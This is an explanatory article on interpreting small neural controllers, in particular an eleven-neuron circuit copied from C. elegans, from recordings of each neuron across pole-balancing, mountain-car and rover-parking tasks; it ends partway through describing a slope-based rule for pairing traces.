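# Explaining small neural controllers from recordings of their individual neurons

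## Small neural controllers and what an activity trace records

A neural controller is an artificial neural network that controls a machine, real or simulated. At each moment it receives a few measurements, such as the angle of a pole or the position of a car, and returns an action, such as a push to the left. Machine-learning researchers also call it a policy. Many controllers have too many neurons to study one at a time, but a dozen or so are enough to balance a pole on a cart or drive a car out of a valley. At that size a researcher can record every neuron through a whole run, compare the recordings with the machine's behaviour, and try to work out how each neuron contributes to the task.

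A circuit of eleven neurons from the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a good test case for explaining a controller from recordings of its neurons. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) copied the circuit's wiring into software, retuned it for control tasks unrelated to worms, and called the result a "neuronal circuit policy". In *A Natural Lottery Ticket Winner*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020) renamed it an "ordinary neural circuit" and described its dynamics as "fully interpretable at the cell-level". "Worm circuit" is a plainer name, and it avoids confusion with the "neural circuit policy", a later architecture whose wiring engineers designed. Researchers in artificial life had earlier asked the same kind of question about controllers they evolved.

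### Controllers, episodes and traces

A controller works in a loop, reading sensor values and issuing commands that change the next sensor readings. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The simulator divides each episode into short time steps, up to 1,000 in the pendulum task and 320 in the parking task.

Lechner and colleagues describe the controller as a function that turns an observation and an internal state into an action and a new internal state. The internal state is whatever remains in the neurons from earlier steps. A network without an internal state always responds the same way to the same observation, but a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back on one another, can respond differently. *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a textbook chapter on evolved controllers, notes that a recurrent network can combine inputs over time to make up for information that its sensors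 leave out.

An activity trace is the recorded output of one neuron at every time step of an episode. In the worm circuit that output is a voltage, so a complete recording of a full pendulum episode is eleven lists of 1,000 voltages. The connection strengths stay constant during an episode, so one copy is enough. A researcher also needs the observations and actions, because a voltage is hard to interpret without knowing what the cart and the pole were doing at the time.

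*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found no method that records more than 90 percent of any organism's neurons at once at the resolution of single spikes. *C. elegans* is among the easiest animals to record, with only 302 neurons, all of them named, that mostly use graded signals instead of spikes. Even so, its recordings cover only somewhat more than 100 neurons, according to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024). These recordings measure the fluorescence of a calcium-sensitive protein, which follows the voltage only indirectly.

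Recording neurons is easy in software because the program already has to compute every neuron's voltage and can simply write the values to a file. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists this access among the main differences between studying brains and studying artificial networks, where researchers can read every weight and activation without noise and present any stimulus they like.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly how much it matters to record all the neurons rather than most of them, for networks of four noisy binary units. The goal was to infer each network's integrated information, a measure in bits of how far the network acts as a whole rather than as separate parts. The largest value any such network can reach is 1.21 bits. With one unit unrecorded, networks that differed by as much as 1.13 bits produced identical one-step recordings,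 so more of these recordings from the other three units would not have distinguished them.

Behaviour alone can be even less informative. The same researchers built a recurrent network and a simple feed-forward chain with identical input-output behaviour at a chosen delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell the two apart. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four. The researchers also trained 30 recurrent networks on a single task, each to perfect accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They got those counts by replacing the activity of chosen units with activity from a different input. A complete recording leaves no unrecorded neurons to account for, but it cannot replace that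 kind of experiment.

### Three tasks

The inverted pendulum is a pole hinged to the top of a cart, which the controller can only push left or right along a straight track. Left alone, the pole falls, so the controller has to keep moving the cart underneath it, much as a person balances a broomstick on a palm. The *Inverted Pendulum* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a standard library of test tasks, gives the usual rules. The controller observes four quantities: the position of the cart, the angle of the pole and the velocity of each. It earns one point for every step on which the pole stays within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical, for at most 1,000 steps.

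The worm circuit can take only two of those four quantities as inputs. Lechner, Grosu and Hasani (2017), in *Worm-level Control through Search-based Reinforcement Learning*, first used the pole's angle and angular velocity, in a similar simulator called Roboschool. The circuit reached the maximum of 1,000 points, but the cart drifted slowly and would have hit the end of its track some time after the episode ended. Neither the inputs nor the reward included the cart's position. In 2018 the same three researchers replaced the angular velocity with the cart's position and added a bonus for keeping the upright pole near the centre of the track, which fell from 20 percent at the centre to zero at the ends. This raised the highest possible score to about 1,200. The later circuit receives no velocity as input, so if its pushes depend on how fast the pole is falling, that information has to come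 from its internal state.

In the mountain car task, a car must get from the bottom of a valley to the top of the right-hand hill with an engine too weak to climb it directly. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the engine can change the car's velocity by at most 0.0015 per step, while the slope can change it by up to 0.0025. The car has to roll back up the left side first to gather speed, perhaps several times. The controller observes position and velocity. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and each step subtracts a tenth of the square of the force applied, so a car that reached the goal after 85 steps at full throttle would score 91.5. A car that applies no force scores zero, which is higher than the score of any car that applies force without reaching the goal. This makes the task difficult for a training method that relies only on the score.

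For the third task, Lechner and colleagues trained the circuit to park a wheeled robot, a Pioneer AT-3 rover. They trained it in a custom simulator, with checkpoints along one fixed path: forward, left, forward, right, forward, stop. Each checkpoint had a deadline, at which the circuit lost points in proportion to the rover's distance from the checkpoint. The inputs were a start signal and the rover's two coordinates and orientation, and the outputs were its forward speed and rate of turning. The team then moved the trained circuit to the real robot. They give no measurements of how accurately it parked, only a video and the judgement that the performance was "reasonable". The simulator had no randomness and the path never varied, so each turn always came at about the same moment of the episode. A neuron that is active during the right turn is therefore also active at a certain time, and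 the trace alone is not enough to tell whether its activity is related to the turn or to the time.

### The circuit and its wiring

A tap on the dish makes *C. elegans* crawl forwards or backwards. Biologists traced this reflex to a small group of neurons, the tap-withdrawal circuit, and worked out which of its connections excite and which inhibit. Hasani and colleagues chose it partly because few circuits have been described in that much detail.

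The circuit has three kinds of neuron. Of the four sensory neurons, PLM and PVD respond to touch at the rear of the worm, and ALM and AVM respond to touch at the front. Five interneurons (AVD, PVC, DVA, AVA and AVB) process this input. AVA and AVB are the command neurons, and they compete in the worm. The animal escapes forwards when AVB is more active and backs away when AVA is more active. The two motor neurons, FWD and REV, produce forward and reverse movement, and each represents a group of motor neurons in the animal.

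Twenty-eight synapses join the eleven neurons. About 40 percent of them run from sensory neurons to interneurons, 53 percent run among the interneurons, and the remaining 7 percent, which comes to two synapses, run from the command neurons to the motor neurons. A fully connected network of this size would have 121 connections, so 77 percent of the possible ones are missing. (The published descriptions disagree in small ways. The 2020 paper has "thirty" synapses in its introduction and 28 everywhere else, and the 2018 text leaves DVA out of the list of interneurons although its recordings include it.)

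To use the circuit as a controller, one has to decide which measurement goes to which sensory neuron. Lechner and colleagues made these assignments:

| Sensory neuron | Pendulum | Mountain car | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM | positive pole angle | positive position | y coordinate |
| AVM | negative pole angle | negative position | start signal |
| ALM | positive cart position | positive velocity | orientation |
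| PVD | negative cart position | negative velocity | x coordinate |

The controller's neurons keep their names from the worm. The voltage of PLM, which in the worm responds to a touch near the tail, now represents a pole leaning to one side.

### How a number becomes a voltage

Two neurons represent a variable that can be positive or negative. The positive neuron's voltage stays at −70 millivolts while the variable is zero or below, then rises linearly with the variable until it levels off at −20 millivolts at a preset maximum. The negative neuron responds in the same way to negative values. For the pole angle, the preset limits are ±0.12 radians. A lean of +0.06 radians is half the maximum, so PLM, the positive neuron, is at −45 millivolts and AVM, the negative neuron, stays at −70.

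A neuron's voltage stops changing when its input passes the limits, so its trace can lose information. In the mountain car task, the published limits for position are ±0.02, while the valley runs from −1.2 to 0.6. If those limits are correct and the circuit received the position in the simulator's units, the two position neurons worked almost as switches. Their traces would show which side of zero the car was on, but rarely how far from zero it was.

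The motor neurons reverse the coding, turning voltages into an action. FWD contributes a positive action that rises from zero at −70 millivolts to its maximum at −20, REV contributes a negative action in the same way, and the two are added. In the pendulum circuit, the maximum push is 0.3 units in either direction. With FWD at −45 millivolts and REV at −60, FWD contributes +0.15 and REV −0.06, so the cart gets a push of +0.09. The two neurons can both be partly active at once, so both traces are needed to work out the action.

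Parking needed a different arrangement of outputs because the rover had to turn as well as move. AVA drove the motor neurons for turning right and going forward, and AVB drove those for turning left and going forward. Each command neuron only needed to be on or off, so Lechner and colleagues tried a harder version in which AVA drove right turns and reversing while AVB drove left turns and forward motion. Turning right while moving forward then required both command neurons to be at intermediate levels, and the search found parameters that kept the simulated rover on its path.

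### The membrane equation

The sensory neurons have no dynamics of their own. Their traces are the inputs in another unit. The other neurons follow the standard equation for the voltage across a cell membrane, in which three kinds of current charge or discharge the cell. Let V be the voltage of a neuron and U the voltage of a neuron that sends to it. Then:

C · dV/dt = G · (V_leak − V) + Σ w · s(U) · (E − V) + Σ ŵ · (U − V)

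s(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−σ · (U − μ)))

On the left, C is the capacitance, and a larger C makes the voltage change more slowly. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the neuron's voltage towards its resting value V_leak with strength G.

The second term adds up the contributions of the chemical synapses. Each synapse has a maximum strength w, and the factor s(U) sets the fraction of it that is active, which is close to zero when the sending neuron's voltage is far below the midpoint μ, half at the midpoint, and close to one when it is far above. The steepness σ determines how abruptly this fraction changes. An open synapse pulls the receiving neuron's voltage towards the reversal potential E, which is 0 millivolts for an excitatory synapse and −90 millivolts for an inhibitory one.

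The third term covers gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between two cells. They pull the two voltages towards each other with a constant strength ŵ.

(Anyone who goes back to the originals should take the equation from Hasani and colleagues. The 2018 version of s(U) has a sign slip that would make a synapse close as its sender became more active, and a later preprint has the receiving neuron's own voltage where the sender's belongs.)

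A computer has to advance this equation in steps of some length Δt. Lechner and colleagues used an implicit method, which evaluates the neuron's own voltage at the end of the step and keeps the calculation stable when many synapses are open. It takes the senders' voltages from the previous step. The update is:

V_new = [ (C/Δt) · V_old + G · V_leak + Σ w · s(U) · E + Σ ŵ · U ] / [ C/Δt + G + Σ w · s(U) + Σ ŵ ]

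The new voltage is a weighted average of the old voltage, the resting voltage, the reversal potentials of the open synapses and the voltages of neighbours connected by gap junctions. The old voltage has weight C/Δt, and the other terms are weighted by their conductances.

In this example, a neuron is at rest at −70 millivolts. Its C/Δt is 10, and its leak conductance is 1, with a reversal potential of −70. It has no gap junctions and one excitatory synapse, with weight 2, reversal potential 0, steepness 0.2 and midpoint −40. The sending neuron is at −30 millivolts.

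The sender is 10 millivolts above the midpoint, so s = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × 10)) = 0.881, and the synapse's conductance is 2 × 0.881 = 1.762. The numerator is 10 × (−70) + 1 × (−70) + 1.762 × 0 = −770. The denominator is 10 + 1 + 1.762 = 12.762. The new voltage is −770 / 12.762, or about −60.3 millivolts.

One step has moved the neuron almost 10 millivolts towards zero. If the sender stayed at −30, the next step would bring the neuron to about −52.8, and after many steps it would settle near −25.3, where the leak and the synapse balance. If the sender were at −70 instead, the synapse would be almost closed and the first step would end at −69.97. An open synapse also adds to the denominator, so the neuron's time constant, which determines how quickly it responds, varies during an episode.

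This formula produces every point of a trace. With all eleven traces and the parameters, one can recompute each current at each step and check exactly why a voltage rose or fell. This fully accounts for the changes in voltage but doesn't show what the voltage is for. The four sensory traces only repeat the input, and a fixed rule converts the motor traces into the action, so most of what remains to be explained is the activity of the five interneurons.

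Some published plots show rescaled voltages instead of millivolts. In the 2018 figures, Lechner and colleagues set each neuron's resting voltage to 0, its highest to 1 and its lowest to −1. This makes timing easy to compare across neurons but hides the size of the changes, so a neuron whose voltage varied by two millivolts fills the same range as one whose voltage varied by fifty.

### Training by random search

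The equation has dozens of parameters, which researchers can set by gradient training, evolution or random search. Gradient training uses the actions taken in an episode and the score that followed to work out which direction to shift each parameter. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the classic algorithm, REINFORCE, which after each episode makes the actions that led to high scores more probable and the others less so. Evolution keeps a population of networks, discards the poor performers and replaces them with altered or recombined copies of the good ones. Random search changes a single network's parameters at random and keeps the change if the score improves. Evolution and random search both treat the network as a black box. Even so, *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that random search has proved competitive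 at finding good policies.

The worm circuit keeps the wiring found in the worm. Its parameters came from random search, not from gradient training or from evolving the circuit for these tasks.

An episode can score well by luck, for example when the pole starts almost upright. For the pendulum, Lechner and colleagues therefore ran 20 episodes with each candidate set of parameters and averaged only the worst ten. For the mountain car they averaged all 20, because early in training a lucky success is the only sign that a candidate is promising. Parking had no randomness and needed one episode. They also rescored the current best candidate from time to time, in case its score had been a fluke. The pendulum search ran for 25,000 iterations, or half a million episodes, to train one circuit. Hasani and colleagues added a rule that enlarges the random changes after a success and shrinks them after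 a failure.

The search could adjust each neuron's capacitance, leak conductance and resting voltage, and the strength and steepness of each synapse. It could not add a connection, turn an excitatory synapse into an inhibitory one, or move the midpoint from −40 millivolts. The permitted range for synapse strength starts at zero, however, so the search could silence a connection in the "fixed wiring". Anyone who explains the controller using the worm's wiring diagram therefore has to check that the connections still carry current after training.

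### How well the circuit performs

Hasani and colleagues compared the worm circuit with three other kinds of network. The multilayer perceptron passes signals through its layers in one direction and has no memory. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains. Both were fully connected and had as many neurons as the worm circuit. The third kind had 11 neurons and 28 synapses, like the worm circuit, but was wired at random. All of them learned by the same search method. The table gives the mean score and, in brackets, the share of runs that solved the task.

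| Network | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Worm circuit | 1168.5 (90%) | 91.5 (80%) |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1177.5 (100%) | 95.9 (100%) |
| LSTM | 629.0 (40%) | 97.5 (100%) |
| Random wiring | 138.1 (10%) | 54.0 (50%) |

The worm circuit is only competent on these two tasks, and the perceptron does slightly better on both, and more reliably. Perceptrons trained with two policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and A2C, also scored slightly higher than the worm circuit on the pendulum, at 1187.4 and 1191.2. The worm circuit clearly beat the fully connected networks on a harder task, a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah, scoring 2587.4 points against 1588.9 for the LSTM and 1271.8 for the perceptron. That task has 17 inputs and six outputs, and the circuit needed an extra layer of trainable connections at each end to handle it.

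However, some of these means include failed runs and others leave them out. In the mountain car task, a failed run cannot score above zero and a successful one cannot score above 100. If two runs in ten fail, the mean over all ten is at most 80, so the worm circuit's 91.5 must leave out the failures. Lechner and colleagues say they left failures out of their 2018 results, which contain the same figure of 91.5 ± 6.6, although only a quarter of their twelve circuits had solved the task at the time. The scores for random wiring include failures, according to the caption to an earlier comparison in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018). The LSTM's mean of 629.0 on the pendulum, with a standard deviation of 453, very probably includes them too.

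In that earlier comparison, which the 2020 paper repeats, the worm circuit scores 866.4 on the pendulum with failed runs counted. This is the fairer number to compare with the 138.1 for random wiring. It cannot come from the same runs as the 1168.5, because nine runs averaging 1168.5 and one scoring zero would still average about 1,052. More of the runs that produced the 866.4 must have failed than the 90 percent success rate suggests.

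The worm's circuit still outperforms random circuits, by a factor of six instead of eight. It is hard to tell how much of this advantage comes from the wiring, because the random circuits differed from the worm's both in which neurons connect and in the type of each synapse (excitatory, inhibitory or electrical), which was also chosen at random. A fairer test of the wiring would have kept the worm's mix of synapse types and shuffled only the connections.

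## Reading the traces by eye in the pendulum, mountain car and parking tasks

Lechner and colleagues plotted the traces of three trained worm circuits, one for each task, and wrote a paragraph on each about what the neurons appeared to do. Much of the case for calling the circuit interpretable neuron by neuron rests on these descriptions, which came from looking at plots, without a measurement or an experiment. Their value depends on what the plots can show and on how much of each description one could have written before training.

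### Plotting the traces

Each panel shows one neuron's voltage over one episode, on the rescaled axis that puts its lowest, resting and highest voltages at −1, 0 and 1. The scales above and below zero can therefore be very different, and a trace that looks symmetrical may come from an asymmetrical voltage. For example, if a neuron rests at −60 millivolts and ranges from −65 to −20, and the scale is linear on each side of zero, a rise of 4 millivolts lifts the trace by 0.1, while a fall of 4 millivolts lowers it by 0.8.

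A trace at zero is also easy to mistake for a neuron that is off. Training can set a neuron's resting voltage anywhere between −90 and 0 millivolts, and a chemical synapse is half open when the sending neuron is at −40. With a steepness of 0.2, two neurons resting at −70 and −20 both sit at zero on the plot, but the first keeps its outgoing synapses about 0.25 percent open and the second keeps them 98 percent open.

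For parking, Hasani and colleagues later plotted the activity along the rover's path instead of over time. Each neuron has its own copy of the path, coloured by the neuron's voltage at each point, with lighter colours for more activity. This makes it easy to see that a neuron was active in a particular bend. However, each neuron also has its own colour scale. The marks run from −65 to −55 mV for PLM and from −60 to −20 mV for ALM, so the same pale shade can mean quite different voltages. The plots also discard time, so a long stretch of the trace shrinks to a dot if the rover slows down or waits.

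### The pendulum: two opposed chains

The pendulum plot covers one successful episode. Lechner and colleagues identified two chains of neurons that work against each other. AVM, AVD, AVA and REV keep the pole from falling to the left, and PLM, PVC, AVB and FWD keep it from falling to the right. When the pole leans left, its angle is negative and AVM's voltage rises. AVD and AVA respond, REV becomes more active, and the cart moves left to get back under the pole. When the pole leans right, the other chain responds in the same way and the cart moves right. DVA belongs to neither chain, and Lechner and colleagues describe it as a mediator that couples the two.

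They found this surprising, because the worm's own reflex is also a competition between AVA and AVB. But the description covers only nine of the eleven neurons, those in the two chains and DVA. It leaves out ALM and PVD, which carry the cart's position, although the cart had drifted without that input.

A later analysis in *Re-purposing Compact Neuronal Circuit Policies to Govern Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) fills some of this gap. It followed a pendulum circuit for 20 seconds and used a slope-based rule to relate each neuron to FWD. PVD tended to rise and fall with FWD, so pushes to the right tended to come when the cart was left of centre. PLM and AVB also moved with FWD, while AVM and AVA moved against it, as the two chains would suggest.

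The neurons in the middle of the chains fit less well. PVC moved with FWD only in certain phases, and AVD kept switching between moving with FWD and against it. The command neurons closely followed their motor neurons. From this, Hasani and colleagues concluded that most of the processing takes place in the upper interneurons (AVD, PVC and DVA).

### Where the circuit could get the speed of the pole

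A controller that knows only the current angle of the pole is in trouble. Near the vertical, the angle θ roughly follows

θ″ = a · θ − b · u

where u is the push towards the side the pole is leaning to, and a and b are positive constants. If the push is proportional to the angle, so that u = k · θ, the equation becomes θ″ = −(b · k − a) · θ. With a large enough k the pole no longer falls over, but it swings from side to side and nothing damps the swing. A real controller also reacts late. If the push depends on the angle a short time T ago, which is about θ − T · θ′, the equation gains the term + b · k · T · θ′ and the swings grow. Friction may absorb some of this growth. Otherwise the push has to depend on the rate θ′ as well as on the angle.

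Unlike the 2017 circuit, which Lechner and colleagues gave the rate directly, the 2018 circuit would have to recover it from earlier angles. One slow neuron is enough for this. Suppose a neuron's output y follows the angle with time constant τ:

τ · y′ = θ − y

The gap between the angle and its slow copy is then τ times the copy's rate of change. With a time constant of 0.1 seconds and a pole tipping steadily at 0.2 radians per second, the copy lags by 0.02 radians. If the pole passes the same angle at the same speed on the way back up, the gap has the opposite sign. A command neuron that received the angle by a fast excitatory route and the slow copy by an inhibitory route could respond to this gap.

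The trained parameters show which neurons are slow enough. Hasani and colleagues worked out bounds on each neuron's time constant by holding the voltages of its senders fixed. The membrane equation then takes the form C · dV/dt = A − B · V, where B is the total conductance of the leak, the gap junctions and the open part of the chemical synapses. The time constant is C/B. It is longest when all the chemical synapses are shut and shortest when they are all fully open:

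C / (G + Σw + Σŵ) ≤ τ ≤ C / (G + Σŵ)

Their bounds for the pendulum circuit are in seconds. If 20 seconds is a full episode of 1,000 steps, each step Δt lasts 0.02 seconds. The last column of this table shows the weight of the old voltage in the new one, which is τ / (τ + Δt) in the update formula.

| Neuron | Time constant (seconds) | Weight of the old voltage after one step |
|---|---|---|
| PVC | 0.043 to 0.71 | 68 to 97% |
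| AVD | 0.037 to 0.11 | 65 to 85% |
| REV | 0.0087 | 30% |
| AVB | 0.0046 | 19% |
| DVA | 0.00097 to 0.0025 | 5 to 11% |
| FWD | 0.00037 to 0.0024 | 2 to 11% |
| AVA | 0.00024 to 0.00039 | 1 to 2% |

Only PVC and AVD keep much of their earlier voltage, so they are the most likely places for a memory of the angle. Other neurons could also hold one together, because the interneurons feed back on one another, and a loop of fast neurons can hold a signal for longer than any one of them. Each neuron's input also depends on its senders' voltages at the previous step, so every synapse on a route adds a small delay, and two routes of different lengths deliver angles from different times. Networks from the same family can learn to use history in this way. When Stanusoiu (2025) fed sequences of past observations and actions to liquid time-constant networks, they encoded states that contained nearly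 everything needed to predict what would happen next.

Lechner and colleagues observe that their circuit's neurons work at different speeds, with PVC handling fast undulations and the motor neurons changing more slowly. They don't say where the circuit gets the pole's speed, or connect any neuron with that speed.

Their remark about PVC also seems to conflict with the table, where PVC is the slowest neuron and FWD one of the fastest, though both could be true of the same circuit. A slow neuron that receives a fast ripple still ripples, but more weakly, and the rescaled plot magnifies that ripple. A fast motor neuron changes slowly if its command neuron does. The speed of a trace is therefore a poor guide to the neuron's own time constant.

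The same study also trained the worm circuit on another pole-balancing task, the cart-pole from the rllab library, with angular velocity as an input. An interneuron that had to reconstruct angular velocity in the pendulum circuit would not have had to do so in the cart-pole circuit. Comparing the two would therefore have been useful, but the published plots don't include the cart-pole.

If the bounds are for the circuit in the plot, they also raise a question about the chains. The upper and lower bounds for AVB and REV are identical to two digits, which is possible only if the chemical synapses onto these neurons are, in total, at most a percent or two as strong as their leak and gap junctions. Any signal from PVC must then reach AVB almost entirely through gap junctions.

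The consequences could be larger for REV. If AVA drives REV through a gap junction, REV can follow AVA closely, as the description implies. If the connection is a chemical synapse, the search has almost switched it off, and REV's voltage can vary by only about a millivolt. The two chains would then not compete, and the cart would go left or right depending on whether FWD was weaker or stronger than a nearly constant REV. The two cases could look the same on the rescaled plot.

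### The mountain car: a different route through the same wiring

In the mountain car plot, the neurons' traces oscillate in the same rhythm with growing amplitude, but they peak at different times. The car's motion explains both patterns. The car climbs higher with each swing, and its position and velocity peak at different times because it moves fastest near the bottom of the valley and stops at the end of each climb. Two of the sensory neurons carry the position and the other two carry the velocity, so any circuit that merely passed on its inputs would produce growing oscillations with shifted peaks.

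Lechner and colleagues also saw every neuron return towards its resting voltage when the car was moving fast to the left, which raises PVD, or was at a positive position, which raises PLM. They attribute this to ALM, which inhibits PVC and AVD, and interpret it as feedback that prevents unstable behaviour.

The timing supports only half of that explanation. ALM represents velocity to the right, so it is active and can inhibit PVC and AVD while the car is climbing the right-hand slope. When the car is rolling left, ALM is at its minimum of −70 millivolts and inhibits them least. It could still play a part then by ceasing to inhibit them. If it had held PVC and AVD below rest during the run to the right, they would drift back up once the car turned round. Computing the current through ALM's synapses at those steps, using the traces and the parameters, could settle the question.

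The push is the most informative part of the description. Each time the car reached its furthest point on the left, AVM, AVD, AVB and FWD gave it a pulse of force to the right. The timing is good because force adds energy to the car only when it acts in the direction of motion, and the car is about to roll right. Pausing between pulses also helps the score, since every step of force lowers it.

AVM and AVD work through AVB and FWD here, whereas in the pendulum circuit, which has the same wiring, they worked through AVA and REV. AVA and AVB still drive their motor neurons, and the more active of the two still has the more active motor neuron, but they no longer strictly alternate.

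AVD's time constant also changed between tasks. Hasani and colleagues calculated that it lay between 37 and 110 milliseconds in the pendulum circuit and below half a millisecond in the mountain car circuit. AVD could therefore retain past inputs in the pendulum task but do little more than relay present ones in the mountain car task.

The published limits don't fit AVM's role in this chain. They make AVM almost a switch, on at negative positions and off at positive ones. In the simulator's coordinates, the bottom of the valley is near −0.5 and zero is some way up the right-hand slope, so AVM would be at full voltage for nearly the whole episode and could not mark the left-hand extreme. Either the circuit received a shifted or rescaled position, or something else times the push. PVD is a candidate, because it falls back to its minimum as the car stops rolling left.

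### Parking: a sequence of turns

In the parking circuit, AVM receives the start signal. Lechner and colleagues report that the rover then turned left while moving forward, with AVB driving FWD and LFT, the motor neuron for left turns. The rover continued forward and began its right turn, with AVA driving FWD and RGT, the motor neuron for right turns. AVD's voltage was low during left turns and high during right turns, which they took to mean that AVD had learned to control the turning. They describe PVC and DVA as "pre-command" neurons, which convert sensory and network inputs into a form AVB can use. Later path drawings by Hasani and colleagues also show AVB and LFT active in the left turn and AVA highly active in the right turn.

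The finding about AVD is specific, and the traces could have contradicted it. But the path has only one left turn and one right turn, so the finding depends on a single comparison. The two turns also differ in when they happen, where the rover is and which way it is facing. AVD's activity could therefore reflect the rover's coordinates or orientation, or input from another neuron that tracks time. AVD probably does not track time by itself, since its time constant in this circuit is at most a millisecond.

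The role described for PVC and DVA is much less specific. They combine inputs and pass on the result, which follows from their position between the sensory neurons and the command neurons. It's hard to think of a trace that would have contradicted this description.

Descriptions by eye can also change while the data stay the same. In 2018, Hasani and colleagues wrote that the time constants in the parking circuit did not change significantly, and suggested that the circuit had enough neurons to share the work. In 2020, Hasani and colleagues singled out PVC and AVA in the same circuit because their time constants changed significantly, and linked this to their role in switching between phases. The published ranges are identical in both papers, at 0.013 to 0.37 seconds for PVC and 0.12 to 0.56 seconds for AVA. These ranges are the limits the parameters allow, and how much a time constant changed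 during the episode depends on how far the synapses opened.

### What the set-up decides in advance

Some of these observations would hold for any circuit that solved the task. Fixed rules tie the sensory traces to the inputs and the motor traces to the action, so PLM rises when the pole leans right, and FWD rises when the cart gets a stronger push to the right, regardless of what the circuit learned in training.

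The circuit design constrains the command neurons almost as much. Each motor neuron in the pendulum and mountain car circuits receives its input from one command neuron, so a varying signal can reach FWD only through AVB, and REV only through AVA. In parking, AVA drives right turns by design, so it would have been surprising to find it inactive in the right turn and active in the left.

The task also determines which sensory neuron goes with which motor neuron. To balance a pole that leans left, the cart has to move left, so AVM has to go with REV, and hence with AVA. To build up speed in the valley, the car has to push right after rolling up the left-hand side, so a neuron that signals "left" has to go with FWD, and hence with AVB.

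That leaves the upper interneurons. According to Hasani and colleagues, the sensory neurons connect to the rest of the circuit through them, so each chain has to include at least one. The search could influence which ones mattered by changing the connection strengths.

| Observation | What the set-up decides | What training could decide |
|---|---|---|
| AVM is active when the pole leans left | All of it | Nothing |
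| AVB is active when FWD is | AVB is FWD's only source of input | How strongly FWD responds |
| AVM goes with REV in the pendulum and with FWD in the mountain car | The direction of push that works | Little |
| AVA is active in the right turn | AVA drives the motor neuron for right turns | How strongly, and when |
| AVD links AVM to AVA in the pendulum and to AVB in the mountain car | Some upper interneuron has to | Which one, and how quickly it responds |
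| AVD is low in the left turn and high in the right | Nothing directly | All of it |

The upper interneuron is the real discovery in each chain of four neurons, but in the pendulum task it is also the least certain part. Lechner and colleagues placed PVC and AVD in the middle of the two chains, but the relation of these neurons to FWD changed during the 20 seconds that Hasani and colleagues analysed. A fixed chain therefore describes, at best, only some phases of the episode.

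The alternation between AVA and AVB is a partial exception, because the set-up encourages it but does not force it. The two command neurons drive opposite actions, so alternating them is the obvious way to push in both directions, but a circuit can also do this by holding one motor neuron steady and varying the other. The alternation was incomplete in the mountain car circuit, which shows that training does not always produce it in full.

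### When "on" and "off" are not enough

Reading AVA as a switch for "right" and AVB as a switch for "left" is natural in the easier parking set-up but fails in the harder version that Lechner and colleagues tried. In that version, AVA also makes the rover reverse and only AVB drives it forward, so neither neuron alone can move the rover forward while turning it right.

Activating both AVA and AVB works only if the four motor neurons respond unequally. If they all responded equally, turning right would require AVA to be more active than AVB, and moving forward would require the opposite. Training can make their responses unequal by adjusting their own parameters and the strengths of their synapses.

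An example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Let the activity of each command neuron range from 0 to 1. Multiply AVA's activity by 1 for turning right and by 0.3 for reversing, and AVB's by 0.5 for turning left and by 1 for moving forward. With AVB constant at 0.8, the level of AVA alone steers the rover:

| AVA | Turn | Forward speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 to the left | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | none | 0.68 |
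| 0.8 | 0.4 to the right | 0.56 |

Here AVB is equally active in left turns, right turns and on the straight, so the label "left" would be wrong. An intermediate level of AVA means "straight ahead", which can't be represented if neurons are labelled only "on" or "off". Interpreting either neuron requires knowing the level of the other.

Lechner and colleagues made a video of the retrained circuit's successful drive but gave no neuron-by-neuron description to set beside the one for the easier version. (The path drawings from 2020 include a panel for REV, a reversing neuron that the easier version did not need, so they may come from the harder one.)

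### One episode of one circuit

A single successful episode is enough to show that something is possible. The pendulum plot shows that a circuit with the worm's wiring can balance a pole while AVA and AVB alternate. The mountain car plot shows that AVD does not always work through AVA.

Claims about what a neuron does in general need more episodes. The pendulum starts from a different position each time, and a start far from the centre of the track might give ALM and PVD a visible role. A longer episode might show the cart correcting a drift. The parking simulator, by contrast, has no randomness, so a second run of the same circuit would give exactly the same traces. One episode therefore covers everything that circuit does in simulation, but it cannot show how the neurons respond when the real rover strays from the path.

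One trained circuit also may not be representative of the others. Lechner and colleagues trained twelve for each task. All twelve pendulum circuits succeeded, but nobody has reported whether they all formed the same two chains. They may not have, since the 30 networks that He and colleagues trained on a single task spread the answer over different numbers of units.

Nine of the twelve mountain car circuits failed to solve the task in the time allowed, and their traces would make a good comparison with those of the three that succeeded. If a failed circuit also has synchronised neurons with shifted peaks, those features do not explain success. If AVD links AVM to AVB only in the circuits that reach the top, the link is more likely to matter, but testing whether the circuit needs it would require silencing AVD.

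## Measuring how pairs of traces move together

A number that readers can recompute is better evidence than a description of a plot. In 2018, Hasani and colleagues proposed a rule that compares a neuron's trace with a motor neuron's and labels the first neuron a positive contributor, a negative contributor, or one that switches between the two. A 2020 paper by Hasani and colleagues applied the rule to the parking circuit. The calculation is simple, but the rule as printed contradicts itself, and even a corrected version does not measure contribution.

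### From two traces to one label

The method starts with a plot of one neuron's voltage against another's, with one point for each time step of the episode. The points lie along a rising line if the two neurons always rise and fall together, and along a falling line if they always move in opposite directions. If one neuron follows the other with a steady delay, the points form a loop.

The next step is to calculate the slope between each point and the one after it, which is the change in the vertical-axis voltage divided by the change in the horizontal-axis voltage. An episode with T points has T − 1 slopes. If AVB, on the horizontal axis, rises by 4 millivolts while FWD, on the vertical axis, rises by 2, the slope is 0.5. If AVB then falls by 1 millivolt while FWD rises by 1, the next slope is −1.

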